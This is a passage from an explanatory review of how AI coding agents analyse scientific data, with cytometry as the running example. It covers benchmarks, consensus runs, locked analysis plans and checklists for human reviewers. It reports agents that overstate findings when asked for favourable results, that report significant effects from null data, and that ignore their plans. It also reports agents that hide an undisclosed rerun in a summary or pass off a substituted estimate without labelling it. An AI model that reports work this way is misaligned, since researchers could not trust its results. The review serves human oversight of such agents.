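Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the immigration question. Assigning the agents the belief that immigration reduces support changed their methods but not their average estimates, and had little effect on their conclusions. These models were newer, which may explain the difference. *Inference after coding agents* also describes the latest models as resistant to assigned beliefs. The agents also had less opportunity to select, because they reported a whole set of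 estimates, whereas Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one result out of 100.

An explicit request had a much larger effect on one of the agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex it rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its interpretation of them did, so comparing only the estimates would have missed the problem. Twelve of its 20 plans contained no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared it anyway.

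Much milder wording can also produce false findings. *Inference after coding agents* describes a test in which four agents received simulated data with no real effects and a request for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but they chose which tests to count only after seeing the data, so the correction did not restore the 5% error rate.

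A busy scientist might easily type a request like that. Finch's prompt was more neutral, asking whether any drugs significantly increased the signal. The Robin preprint contains no test of whether this wording affected Finch's choices.

### Robin's consensus

Ghareeb and colleagues report that Robin can launch ten Finch runs with the same prompt and data to allow for differences between runs. A meta-analysis then combines their outputs into one conclusion.

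The preprint shows this for RNA sequencing. Eight runs searched for genes that respond to Y-27632, and Finch counted how many runs identified each gene. The consensus highlights genes found in more than half of the runs.

A vote like this removes most false findings that arise by chance in individual runs. If each run has an independent 10% chance of wrongly listing a particular gene, the chance that five or more runs list it is about 0.04%. The vote also removes real findings that most runs miss. A gene that each run has a 40% chance of detecting has only about a 17% chance of getting five votes.

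But the runs are not independent, because all eight used the same samples. If a gene is more active in the treated samples by chance, nearly every run that analyses the counts competently will list it. The vote can remove a gene that is on one list because of a coding mistake, but not one that is on all the lists because of sampling error.

For cytometry, the preprint shows the human analysis and the gates from one run, described as representative. It doesn't report how much results varied across runs, and readers can't tell whether the 7.5-fold figure for ripasudil came from a single run or a consensus. Knowing the variation would have helped to explain the disagreement with the human. If other runs had given values near 1.75, the 7.5 would look like a chance result of one run. If all of them had given about 7.5, the cause would have to be something the runs shared.

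Combining fold changes is also harder than counting votes for genes. Suppose seven runs give a fold change of 1.8 and three give 6. The mean is about 3.1, which no run produced, and the median is 1.8. Neither shows that the runs fell into two groups, which is the most useful finding because it suggests that one decision caused the difference. A report should therefore include every run's result.

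### How much averaging helps

The reasoning behind the design effect for cells in a well also applies to repeated runs. Runs share some of their error, which can come from the prompt, the model's habits or the data. Let r be the correlation between runs, which here is the shared part's fraction of the variance. For k runs,

variance of the mean = single-run variance × (r + (1 − r)/k)

If ten runs are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to a tenth of its original value, so the standard deviation falls by 68%. If r is 0.6, ten runs reduce the variance only to 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the original, and the standard deviation falls by 20%. The table shows the reduction in standard deviation for other cases.

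| Correlation between runs | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from ten runs to a hundred gains almost nothing.

The runs can also look more reliable than they are. A shared error moves every run by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the spread between them. With r = 0.6, the spread reflects only 40% of the variance. An analyst who treated ten such runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.2 single-run standard deviations, when the true figure is 0.8. A laboratory needs several datasets with known answers to estimate r. It can't do this with one dataset, however many times it repeats the analysis.

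Averaging does not reduce a bias that affects every run. Suppose the true fold change is 1.5, but every run uses the same faulty compensation matrix and the results centre on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean of ten otherwise independent runs will vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but it will still centre on 2.0.

If the well map is wrong, ten runs that use it will all identify the wrong drug. If all ten count cells as replicates, they will all produce tiny p-values. Analysing the same six wells ten times doesn't add any wells or donors.

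Disagreement between runs is therefore more informative than agreement. If runs disagree, at least one decision affects the result, and someone should find out which. In the neuroscience tests, most errors varied from run to run, so repetition would have exposed many of them. Repetition is also cheap, since a run that fitted 100 models in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

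### Fixing the plan in advance

Laboratory staff can also fix the gates, normalisation, replicates and statistical test before anyone sees the treated wells. This leaves only one analysis, so nobody can choose among several based on their results. *Inference after coding agents* accepts that a complete plan would prevent such selection, but objects that it gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

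A partial analysis plan is much weaker than a full one. Bertran and colleagues' agents all had the same quantity to estimate and still disagreed. Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity in advance and still found a similar gap between opposing beliefs.

Even a published description of methods leaves many analysis choices unspecified. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Given a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%, but each reproduced the exact figures about 1% of the time or less. Given the original code, they reproduced essentially all of them. The descriptions had left out details such as how to treat a value that marks missing income.

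The safest plan is therefore a locked pipeline, analysis code whose steps and parameters are fixed before anyone sees the data to be judged. An agent can still help write the code, and could explore a pilot plate freely to do so. People would then review the code, freeze it and run it on new plates. The pilot plate should stay out of the final test, because the agent chose the analysis to suit that plate.

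An agent may not follow a plan that exists only in its own notes. In the same study, Claude Code fitted 2.6 times as many models as it had planned, and the human teams fitted 1.8 times as many as they had planned. Codex kept to its plan on average. Extra models can be useful checks, but each also gives the agent another result it could report. The plan should also include a rule for the conclusion, such as the minimum fold change and maximum p-value for calling a drug a hit.

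The main drawback of a fixed plan is that it can be wrong. If a drug enlarges the cells so that they fall outside the gate used to exclude debris, the locked code will discard them. People should be able to depart from the plan in such cases, provided they also report the planned result. A fixed plan also doesn't show how much the result depends on its choices. The p-value may be valid even though another reasonable gate would have halved the fold change.

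When nobody fixed a plan, it may be possible to correct the p-value afterwards. The method in *Inference after coding agents* draws many smaller samples from the original data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. It divides them into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher. Fresh agents then analyse samples from both groups, and the researcher counts how often they choose the same analysis as the original agent did:

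corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is the share of agents that choose the analysis when its result looks favourable, and b is the share that choose it when the result doesn't. If p is 0.03, a is 60% and b is 25%, the corrected value is about 0.07. If a and b are equal, the agent's choice didn't depend on the result and p stays at 0.03. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

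This method needs a large dataset and many extra runs. It won't work for a comparison of three wells with three wells, because a subsample of those six wells would be too small to analyse. Sampling cells instead would repeat the mistake of treating cells as replicates. The correction also assumes that the agent's code is right and that nobody revised the prompt after seeing a result.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

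A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports every result. A chart of 36 analyses can show the fold changes in order of size, with the gate and normalisation used for each. In the earlier illustration, the fold change was 1.75 without background subtraction and 7.5 with it, so the results would fall into two groups and the reader would see that subtraction had caused the split.

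Miao and colleagues built a multiverse for the immigration question from the models their agents had fitted. Of the 4,392 models that passed the AI review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. This range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so in this dataset the choice of method mattered more than sampling error. The whole set cost about $100.

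The researchers then used this set to judge individual results by their "m-value", which is roughly the share of analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. One human team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors from zero but had an m-value of 0.03, so only about 3% of the analyses gave a result at least as extreme. An unusual result may still be right, since the analysis that produced it may be the best one.

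These shares are easy to misread as probabilities. If 30 of 36 analyses favour a drug, that does not mean it has an 83% chance of working, because the share depends on which analyses are included. Someone who adds ten slight variations of one gate counts that gate ten more times. *Inference after coding agents* objects to the m-value on similar grounds, because adding agents with an extreme belief can make an extreme result look typical even though the data haven't changed.

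The hard part is deciding which analyses belong in the set. Including an indefensible gate widens the range of results for no good reason, and leaving out a defensible one makes the result look more robust than it is. Balaji and colleagues report that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. Some decisions appear only in the code, not in the written report. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that a single AI auditor rated the options for each paper, and that nobody knows how much another agent's ratings would have differed.

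In a cytometry laboratory, an agent could propose the list, and a cytometrist could strike out the bad gates before seeing any results. The cytometrist's time will probably cost far more than the computing. A multiverse also can't reveal an error that all its analyses share, such as a wrong well map.

### Runs by different models

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends running any analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. Different models should share fewer tendencies, which would make their runs less correlated and averaging more effective.

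How much repeated analyses differ depends on the models. Alizadeh and colleagues scored the overlap in method between pairs of analyses, from 0 for no shared choices to 1 for identical ones. The median was 0.70 for two Codex analyses and 0.55 for one from Codex and one from Claude Code, so adding Claude Code to a set of Codex runs would bring in new approaches. Two Claude Code analyses scored only about 0.45, so adding Codex to a set of Claude Code runs would add less variety. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, and on one outcome both agents' results differed from the human results in the same direction. The scores compare methods rather than errors, but they suggest that models from different companies can share a bias.

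A second model can also add errors. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 18% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% by Qwen3 Coder. Weighting the two models equally could make the consensus worse than Sonnet's runs alone. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have favoured its own style of work. Even so, a laboratory should check each model separately before combining their results.

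The agents should not see one another's work until all have submitted their results, since they may imitate it. If their results then disagree, the intermediate numbers from each analysis are a better guide than a majority vote.

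## How often analysis agents make errors, and of what kind

Comparing runs shows where agents disagree but not how often they are wrong, which a laboratory needs to know before acting on a result. The best-known test for biological data is BixBench, which FutureHouse introduced in 2025. An agent receives the files from a real study and has to find something that requires analysing them, such as a count of genetic variants. In the first tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered at most 17% of nearly 300 open-ended questions correctly. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, they did no better than guessing.

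Scores have since passed 80%. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reports that an agent called Bioinfoysis answered 169 of 205 questions correctly (82.4%), 7.3 points ahead of the next system. The set of questions has shrunk, but that explains little of the rise. Even if all the questions answered correctly in the early test were among the 205 that remain, the early score would have been only about 25%.

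### Rebuilding whole studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a much harder version of the task from Edison Scientific, gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies and asked for 138 result files, such as tables of gene activity. The prompts named the tools, parameters and filters to use. A program scored each file against the published version, and files scoring at least 0.80 passed. Expert reviews helped set that threshold at the point where the main biological meaning is preserved.

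GPT-5.6 Sol did best, reproducing an average of 48% of the files in each task. Kimi K3 reached 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both reached 46%. These scores measure agreement with the published studies, but they don't show how many files a human analyst would have reproduced from the same instructions.

The other 52% includes obvious failures as well as silent errors. Some runs stopped before producing every file. Claude Opus 5 scored 41% partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three tasks, which a person could have fixed in minutes. The headline score does not show how many files were complete and well formatted but wrong, which is what a laboratory would most like to know.

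The average score fell from 36% on tasks with less than 100 GB of raw data to 10% on larger ones. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors also accumulate over long chains of analysis, and files three or more steps from the raw data had the lowest pass rate, at 24%. But files one step away passed less often (30%) than files two steps away (44%), so distance from the raw data can't fully explain the pass rates.

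Other recent benchmarks test different parts of the work. GeneBench-Pro (Koch and colleagues) uses simulated genetic data, which may contain deliberate faults. Because the data are simulated, the correct answers are known without relying on a published analysis. Each of the 129 problems requires 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions, and the benchmark's developers estimate that one problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. *BIABench* (2026) covers measurements from microscope images, which are closer to cytometry than genetic data are, and repeats every test three times.

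An agent's benchmark score depends on the whole system, not only the model. *BIABench* cites a finding from another benchmark, BiomniBench, that changing the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can change scores by more than upgrading the model by a generation. A laboratory that runs a high-scoring model in a different harness may therefore get quite different results.

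An agent can complete an analysis using the wrong data. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents completed standard bioinformatics pipelines at high rates, but chose files by shallow rules and did little to check their inputs. In a cytometry folder, such an agent could analyse the calibration beads instead of the samples.

### Still no scored test on FCS files

No published test appears to give an agent a folder of raw FCS files and score the whole analysis. Sixteen of the 20 *BixBench3* tasks use data on gene activity. The closest evidence for cytometry is therefore still the comparison of Robin with one human analyst, in which the right answer was not known.

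The missing test matters because even instructions written by people can contain mistakes. The sample prompt from Scripps AI Enablement has Claude Code take the logarithm of every fluorescence channel and save the events in one table, which the recipe then passes to another program for compensation. But leaked light adds up on the original scale, so compensation has to come before the logarithm. If the saved table holds only the transformed values, an agent that follows the recipe perfectly will subtract the wrong amounts from every cell. A test with known answers would expose this error on the first run.

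### Expert checks on Kosmos

Benchmarks grade short answers or files, but scientists usually receive a written report. Kosmos, Edison Scientific's AI scientist, produces reports that combine its own data analysis with published research. For the 2025 paper that introduced it, independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate.

The scientists accepted 47 of 55 statements based on data analysis (85.5%) and 23 of 28 based on the literature (82.1%), but only 11 of 19 that combined findings into an interpretation (57.9%). With so few interpretations, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

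At 85.5% accuracy, a report with 20 data analysis statements would contain about three wrong ones, and a reader could not tell from the prose which they were. Busy readers are also most likely to remember and act on the interpretations.

### Good plans and wrong code in a clinical analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) gives the most detailed account of errors within an analysis. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital used public data on 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration. The original study's R script was also public, so they could compare an agent's code and results with a validated analysis.

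Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products: Chat, Code and Cowork, the last of which has the most freedom. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the outcomes to study, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan written by people. A researcher compared the results with the reference values and, where they differed, read the code to find out why. One of the original study's authors confirmed the findings.

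All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right statistical methods, but its code was less reliable. The main outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a chart. The reference analysis of this outcome included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs included only 5,794 because the agent had excluded the eyes exactly on a boundary, the kind of mistake caused by typing ">" instead of "≥".

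Despite the loss of 184 eyes, the median time to the outcome stayed almost identical to the reference. The concordance, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was also almost identical in most of these runs. Someone who checked only those figures would have approved the analysis. Repeating it wouldn't have helped much to reveal the mistake, because all six Chat and Code runs made it.

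With the detailed plan, the agent got the number of eyes right in seven of the eight runs that finished, but it repeatedly included the number of injections in the main statistical model, despite an instruction in the plan, with reasons, to leave it out. The reference hazard ratio was 1.434, meaning that eyes whose starting vision was five letters better reached the outcome at a rate about 43% higher. Four of the eight runs gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, roughly halving the apparent effect.

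A better plan didn't reliably produce better code. One of the agent's two best plans led to a script that crashed and the other to a hazard ratio of 1.329, while the vaguest plan led to an analysis of the correct set of eyes. Nine runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that approving a plan isn't the same as approving the analysis.

The paper sorts the errors by the stage at which they entered.

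| Stage | Kinds of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | The same gaps in all three plans written in Code; vague wording | A plan says that the injection count "may be used" |
| Turning the plan into code | Departures from the plan; wrong boundaries; a change of programming language; poor clinical judgement; no checks of assumptions | The agent leaves out 184 eyes |
| Reporting the results | An undisclosed rerun; a biased result taken at face value | The script crashes, and the summary gives results from a corrected version without mentioning it |
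| Interpreting the results | Unsupported claims; explanations for impossible findings | The agent declares one drug superior when the original study found no difference for that outcome |

In one Cowork run, an error carried through several of these stages. The agent used Python instead of R and split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better than the correct one. The agent also reversed the direction of the effect for a second outcome, the duration of good vision, reporting that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. It wrote an explanation for this unexpected result when it should have rechecked its code.

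The agent usually copied numbers correctly from the output to the report. Of 17 written summaries, reviewers found eight fully satisfactory, seven with a minor issue and two with serious problems. However, the summaries often accurately described analyses that contained errors.

The agent did not test the statistical model's main assumption in any of the original runs, but when the researchers asked for diagnostic tests, it ran them successfully in 17 of 18 runs. This result comes from one AI model on one clean dataset, and newer AI models may behave differently. Even so, a laboratory can easily add such a request to its prompt.

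### How a misplaced label produced a wrong answer

A much smaller slip shows how later steps can build on an error. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) opens with a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) documents a case with the same question, probably the one in the article, in which the agent ran on GPT-4o and had 29 tools.

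The question gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text. Acetonitrile, for example, is CC#N. The agent correctly chose a tool that predicts side effects, but typed the label "SMILES:" in front of the structure. The tool tried to read the label as part of the molecule and reported that the SMILES was invalid.

At this point the error was easy to fix. But the agent concluded that the structure itself was wrong and sent it, with the label still in place, to a second tool that rewrites structures in a standard form. That tool failed too, because of the label. The agent took this as confirmation that the structure was wrong, although both tools had received the same bad input.

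The agent then asked a general AI tool for an analysis based on a description of the molecule. This tool didn't need a valid structure, so the agent could reach an answer without one, but it incorrectly answered yes.

The agent had worked around the cause of the error messages instead of fixing it, so the error remained but was no longer visible. The change of method probably mattered, because GPT-4o answered 44% of 50 questions about side effects correctly without tools and 70% with them. The dedicated tool might still have been wrong about this molecule, but the agent never got its prediction.

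The same thing could easily happen with an FCS file. If a compensation function rejects the matrix because one channel name has an extra space, an agent might decide that the matrix is corrupt and continue without it, and the final bar chart would look normal.

Errors caused by badly formatted input were rare in that study. A chemistry expert helped to classify 102 failures on specialised tasks, and over 99% came from tools that returned wrong predictions, so badly formatted input can account for at most one. On 64 failed exam-style questions, more than 90% of the errors were in the agent's reasoning.

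In some current tests, agents give a tool the wrong input more often than they choose the wrong tool. *DrugCoding* (2026) compares its own agent with general coding agents on drug-design tasks. The general agents chose the wrong tool in 60 to 63 cases, but chose the right tools and gave them the wrong molecule in 398 to 494. *DrugCoding*'s own agent made this second error in 111 cases. These counts show that newer models still give tools wrong inputs, but not that the problem has grown, because the tasks differ from those of 2024.

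### Why later steps miss an early error

Agents' errors often become visible only several steps after they occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs by general-purpose agents, which were not analysing laboratory data. The typical error passed through five recorded steps before its first visible symptom. Seventy-two runs ended with a wrong output, and the other 23 ended with no answer.

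Misread observations seem to take longer to surface than invented facts. In one collection of runs, the median was 8.5 steps for misread observations and 5 for invented facts, though the first figure comes from only ten cases. The difference may be because a misread number comes from a real file, so the agent has less reason to question it in later steps.

The evidence needed to catch an error is often already in the run's record. In 90% of the failed runs by one system, Magentic-One, the agents had not used recorded information that contradicted the error. *Crucible* (2026) describes a similar case in chemistry. A tool showed that a candidate molecule had the wrong formula, but the agent, running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, still ranked it first as the "most plausible real compound" and put a candidate with the right formula second.

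*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models by inserting misleading information or reasoning at different stages of scientific tasks. The agents often carried on without noticing. Once a failure had spread beyond the turn in which it began, it was much more likely to persist than to disappear.

Errors may also begin very early. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) found at least one error in 116 scientific runs, and in 68.1% of those runs the first error came when the agent first used a tool. The paper warns that its test set-up may have caused this. If the pattern holds for cytometry, the file-reading step and the well map deserve more attention than the final statistical test.

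### Which errors better models have reduced

Agent failures fall into four broad kinds: faults in the code, poor scientific judgement, fabricated or substituted data, and reports that don't match the analysis. One run can contain several of them, but it helps to separate them because they haven't all declined together.

Code faults that stop an analysis have probably declined the most. In *BixBench3*, an AI judge labelled the failures in each run. Stopping early and repeating the same failed step were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring runs as in runs overall. Of the 65 highest-scoring runs, one stopped early and none got stuck repeating a step. Agents still write code that runs but does the wrong thing, as in the case of the 184 missing eyes.

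Poor scientific judgement has been more persistent. Wrong settings for a method were less common in the lowest-scoring *BixBench3* runs, probably because those runs broke down before the settings mattered. As agents finish more of their analyses, errors of judgement are likely to make up a larger share of all errors. The failures on hypothesis tests described earlier fit this pattern, since most came from choosing the wrong model or mishandling flawed data.

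In one form of fabrication, an agent fills a file with placeholder numbers because it couldn't complete the analysis. This was also concentrated in the weakest *BixBench3* runs, which suggests that it becomes rarer as agents become more capable.

Substitution is a subtler error that capable agents still make. In another *Crucible* case, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations of a molecule's energy, and the software rejected four. The agent recognised that the other four were "not enough" for the method it had chosen. It then took a correction from a different shape of the molecule, scaled it, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. A scientist might make a similar estimate, but would be expected to label it as one.

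Judging by the clinical study, reports that misstate the numbers now seem to be uncommon, but reports that misdescribe the work are harder to rule out. After the undisclosed rerun, the report described the second script correctly but didn't mention the first, so a reader who opened the first script would have been checking code that didn't produce the results. GPT-5.4 did something similar with the cancer dataset described earlier, when it mentioned the outliers and then ran a test that didn't account for them.

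Most of this evidence compares strong and weak runs at a single point in time rather than following the same tasks through successive models, so the conclusions about progress are inferences. They are strongest for crashes and unfinished work, where rising BixBench scores also support them.

### Why benchmark scores can overstate reliability

An agent's accuracy can rise while its number of silent errors, or wrong results that look right, stays the same. Suppose that out of 100 analyses, an older agent gets 40 right, fails visibly on 50 and makes silent errors on 10. A newer agent gets 85 right, fails visibly on 5 and still makes silent errors on 10. The laboratory may also check the newer agent's results less carefully, because visible failures are now rare.

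Benchmarks also make many decisions in advance. The prompts in *BixBench3* specify the method because an agent that chose a different valid one could get a low score. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can decide which analyses are worth doing. A scientist with a new assay may not know the right method and may rely on the agent to choose it.

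Multiple-choice options can also raise an agent's score. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* describes how, in BixBench's multiple-choice format, a second language model reads the agent's answer and notebook and picks the closest option. If the agent calculates 7.1 and the options are 2, 7.5 and 40, the second model can pick 7.5 although the agent never calculated it. Real analyses, such as calculating the fold change for a new drug, don't come with a list of possible answers.

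A model may have learned the published result in training. When the clinical researchers questioned Claude without giving it any files, it could retrieve the study's cohort size of 5,978, possibly through a web search. But in its own analyses it reported 5,794 and did not correct the figure, so it evidently didn't take the number from memory. Memory of the study may still have helped it choose the right statistical methods, which would make its plans look better than they would for an unpublished study.

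A benchmark's reference answer can be flawed. The original eye study's code did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, a form of pseudoreplication, and several variables violated the model's assumptions. An agent that copied this approach matched the reference, while one that improved on it might have lost marks, so a benchmark can either overstate or understate an agent's ability.

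Real data are also messier than most test data. The eye dataset had already been cleaned, whereas a folder from a cytometer may contain a mislabelled channel, a failed stain or a file from another experiment. An agent's performance on clean tasks is a poor guide to how well it will handle these problems. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* found that models with higher accuracy on undisturbed tasks sometimes lost more accuracy when given misleading information.

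## What human reviewers should check, and when

Most of the errors described so far are easier to see at the step where they happen than in the final report. For example, a reviewer can spot a shifted well map by comparing it with a plot of the no-bead wells, but not by looking at a bar chart. Reviewers should therefore check each step in order and approve it before the agent builds on it.

### Six checks, in the order of the work

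| Step | What the reviewer must see | What should stop the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Channel and well map | The names of every channel beside the list of stains; every file beside its well | A file without a well or a well without a file; a no-bead well that glows in the bead channel |
| Gates | Each boundary drawn on plots of the control wells | A boundary that cuts through a dense population; a missing gate |
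| Event counts | The number of events left after every gate, in every well | A well that keeps a very different share from the controls, or too few cells for a stable average |
| Normalisation | The raw vehicle, treated and background readings for each plate, beside the corrected ones | A vehicle signal barely above background; a correction that reverses the order of the drugs |
| Unit of replication | The sample size that the test used and a list of what it counted | More replicates than independently treated wells, animals or donors |
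| Final claim | The claim beside the effect size, its uncertainty and the number of tests run | A claim about patients from one cell line; a "hit" without a rule for what counts as one |

No-bead wells should be dark, so a reviewer can use them to check the well map without any statistics. In the earlier example, the agent's code moved every label down by one row. If the row below drug Y had contained no beads, those dark wells would have carried drug Y's label, and the reviewer would have seen a drug that appeared to abolish bead uptake. The check works only if the layout is irregular. A row with a no-bead well at each end looks the same when the code reads it backwards, so whoever designs the plate should put at least one control where a reversal would show.

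Reviewers can't confirm the channel from a table of numbers alone. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that agents must keep units, instrument settings and sample identifiers with the measured values.

Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. When Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales staff to find faults in AI-written data analyses for *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, they spotted explicit errors more often than omissions. An analysis without a doublet gate can look tidy, so the reviewer should write down the expected gates before opening the agent's plots. The agent can also list its steps before it acts, which made its plan easier to inspect and adjust in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of scientists working with an agent.

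To check normalisation, the reviewer can ask for a trial run in which half of the vehicle wells are labelled as drug wells. The fold change should be close to 1. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of automated decisions in a game and a conveyor simulator, applied a similar rule to its own agents, which had to run every analysis script on positive and negative controls before seeing the results. The project's checks caught a statistic that included decisions taken without ammunition and a draft that an agent had shortened without saying so.

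The quickest way to spot pseudoreplication is to check the degrees of freedom in the test output, which grow with the sample size. An ordinary t-test comparing three vehicle wells with three drug wells has 4 degrees of freedom. If the output shows 23,998, the agent has counted 24,000 cells as separate samples instead of the six wells.

Reviewers need to check the final claim separately because an agent can get the estimate right and still overstate the finding, as Claude Code did when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it for favourable results. They also need to know how many tests the agent ran. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the agent of the same name often ran many tests and emphasised the results that passed strict filters, when it should have presented the work as exploratory. The biologist working with it had to look beyond the reported significance to judge what the analyses were worth.

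### Approving gates before revealing the treatments

Suppose a debris gate could reasonably sit in two places, and one gives a fold change of 1.6 and the other 1.2. A reviewer who hopes for a hit can find a plausible reason to prefer the first. If the reviewer doesn't know which wells received the drug, they can judge the gate only by whether it separates cells from debris.

The reviewer needs controls to judge the gates, so some labels must be visible. A workable arrangement is to reveal the labels of the unstained, single-stained and no-bead wells and of two or three vehicle wells. Every other well, including the remaining vehicle wells, gets a code, and someone outside the analysis keeps the key. The keyholder releases the labels only after the reviewer has approved the gates, the plate correction and the rule for excluding a well. Anyone who changes a gate after that should give a reason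 and report the results from both the original and the changed gate.

The agent should also work from codes. The agents that Miao and colleagues tested tended to favour whatever belief they were given, and models also have prior knowledge of famous drugs and genes. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude data on 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers and asked it to rank the best 20 drug targets from those data alone. Replacing the gene names with codes changed 16% of the top 20 on average. For bowel cancer, Claude ranked the well-known gene KRAS fifth under a code but first under its name, and justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs that were not in the data.

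Coded and named lists yielded the same number of approved drug targets, so the experiment doesn't show that blinding gives better answers. Some of the 16% may also be ordinary variation between runs, since Cuccarese seems to have compared only one pair of sessions for each cancer. But an analyst who wants a result from the data alone still has good reason to hide the names, and doing so takes almost no effort. Finch's prompt pointed it to the file that matched wells to drugs, so Finch could have read the drug names before setting a gate.

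The data or the plate layout can reveal what a code stands for. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in bowel cancer is enough to identify KRAS. On a plate, a well's position reveals the drug if each drug has its own row. Shuffling the wells and recoding the file names fixes this, but a very toxic drug is still easy to recognise on a scatter plot.

### A well that keeps 35% of its events

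Suppose the cytometer records 10,000 events from each well, and a reviewer who can't see the drug names receives these counts.

| Events left after | Vehicle wells, average | Coded well 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Debris gate | 9,200 | 4,600 |
| Doublet gate | 8,700 | 4,300 |
| Dead-cell gate | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| Share kept | 80% | 35% |

Reviewers can tell from the final percentages that something is wrong, and can use the rows above them to find where. The debris gate kept 92% of events in the vehicle wells and 46% in well 47. The doublet gate kept almost the same percentage in both. The dead-cell gate kept 92% of the remaining events in the vehicle wells and 81% in well 47, a smaller but still notable difference.

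If the cells died and broke up, the excluded events should be small and many should stain with the viability dye. In that case, removing them was correct, and the report has to describe the drug as toxic at this dose.

If the drug changed the size or shape of healthy cells, the gate is wrong for them, and the plot should show a dense cluster of unstained events across the gate's boundary or just outside it.

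Reviewers can plot events against time to check whether the cytometer clogged or drew in air. Either fault would show as a break or a drift, perhaps in neighbouring wells as well.

Reviewers can ask the keyholder whether the other wells with the same treatment lost as many events, which the keyholder can answer without naming the drug. A loss in only one of three wells suggests a pipetting mistake or an instrument fault, while a loss in all three suggests the drug caused it.

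The missing events could change the conclusion. Suppose 40% of the cells left in well 47 have swallowed beads, against 30% in the vehicle wells, and the well kept 3,500 cells when it should have kept 8,000. The true share would be 17.5% (1,400 of 8,000) if none of the 4,500 missing cells had swallowed a bead, and 74% (5,900 of 8,000) if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but the drug might still have reduced uptake. An agent that reports only 40% against 30% is assuming that the missing cells resemble the remaining ones.

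If the gate is the problem, the agent shouldn't move it for well 47 alone, because the treated and control wells would then have different boundaries. The reviewer can approve a wider gate for the whole plate, provided it doesn't include debris in the controls. If no single gate suits all the wells, the agent should report the loss of cells and give no value for bead uptake.

### An agent that could decline to give a value

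*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026) describes an agent that supervised an existing script, which calculated every number. The agent could choose to return no value but could do little else.

The data came from 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, which an automated laboratory had grown earlier. Each film had a spectrum that recorded how much light passed through it at each photon energy. The script extracted the Urbach energy, which describes how gradually the film's absorption fades just below the energy at which it starts to absorb strongly (the absorption edge). In that region the script fits a straight line:

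ln(absorption) = photon energy / Urbach energy + constant

It accepts a line that rises, is fitted to at least eight points and has an R² of at least 0.995, where 1 means every point lies exactly on the line.

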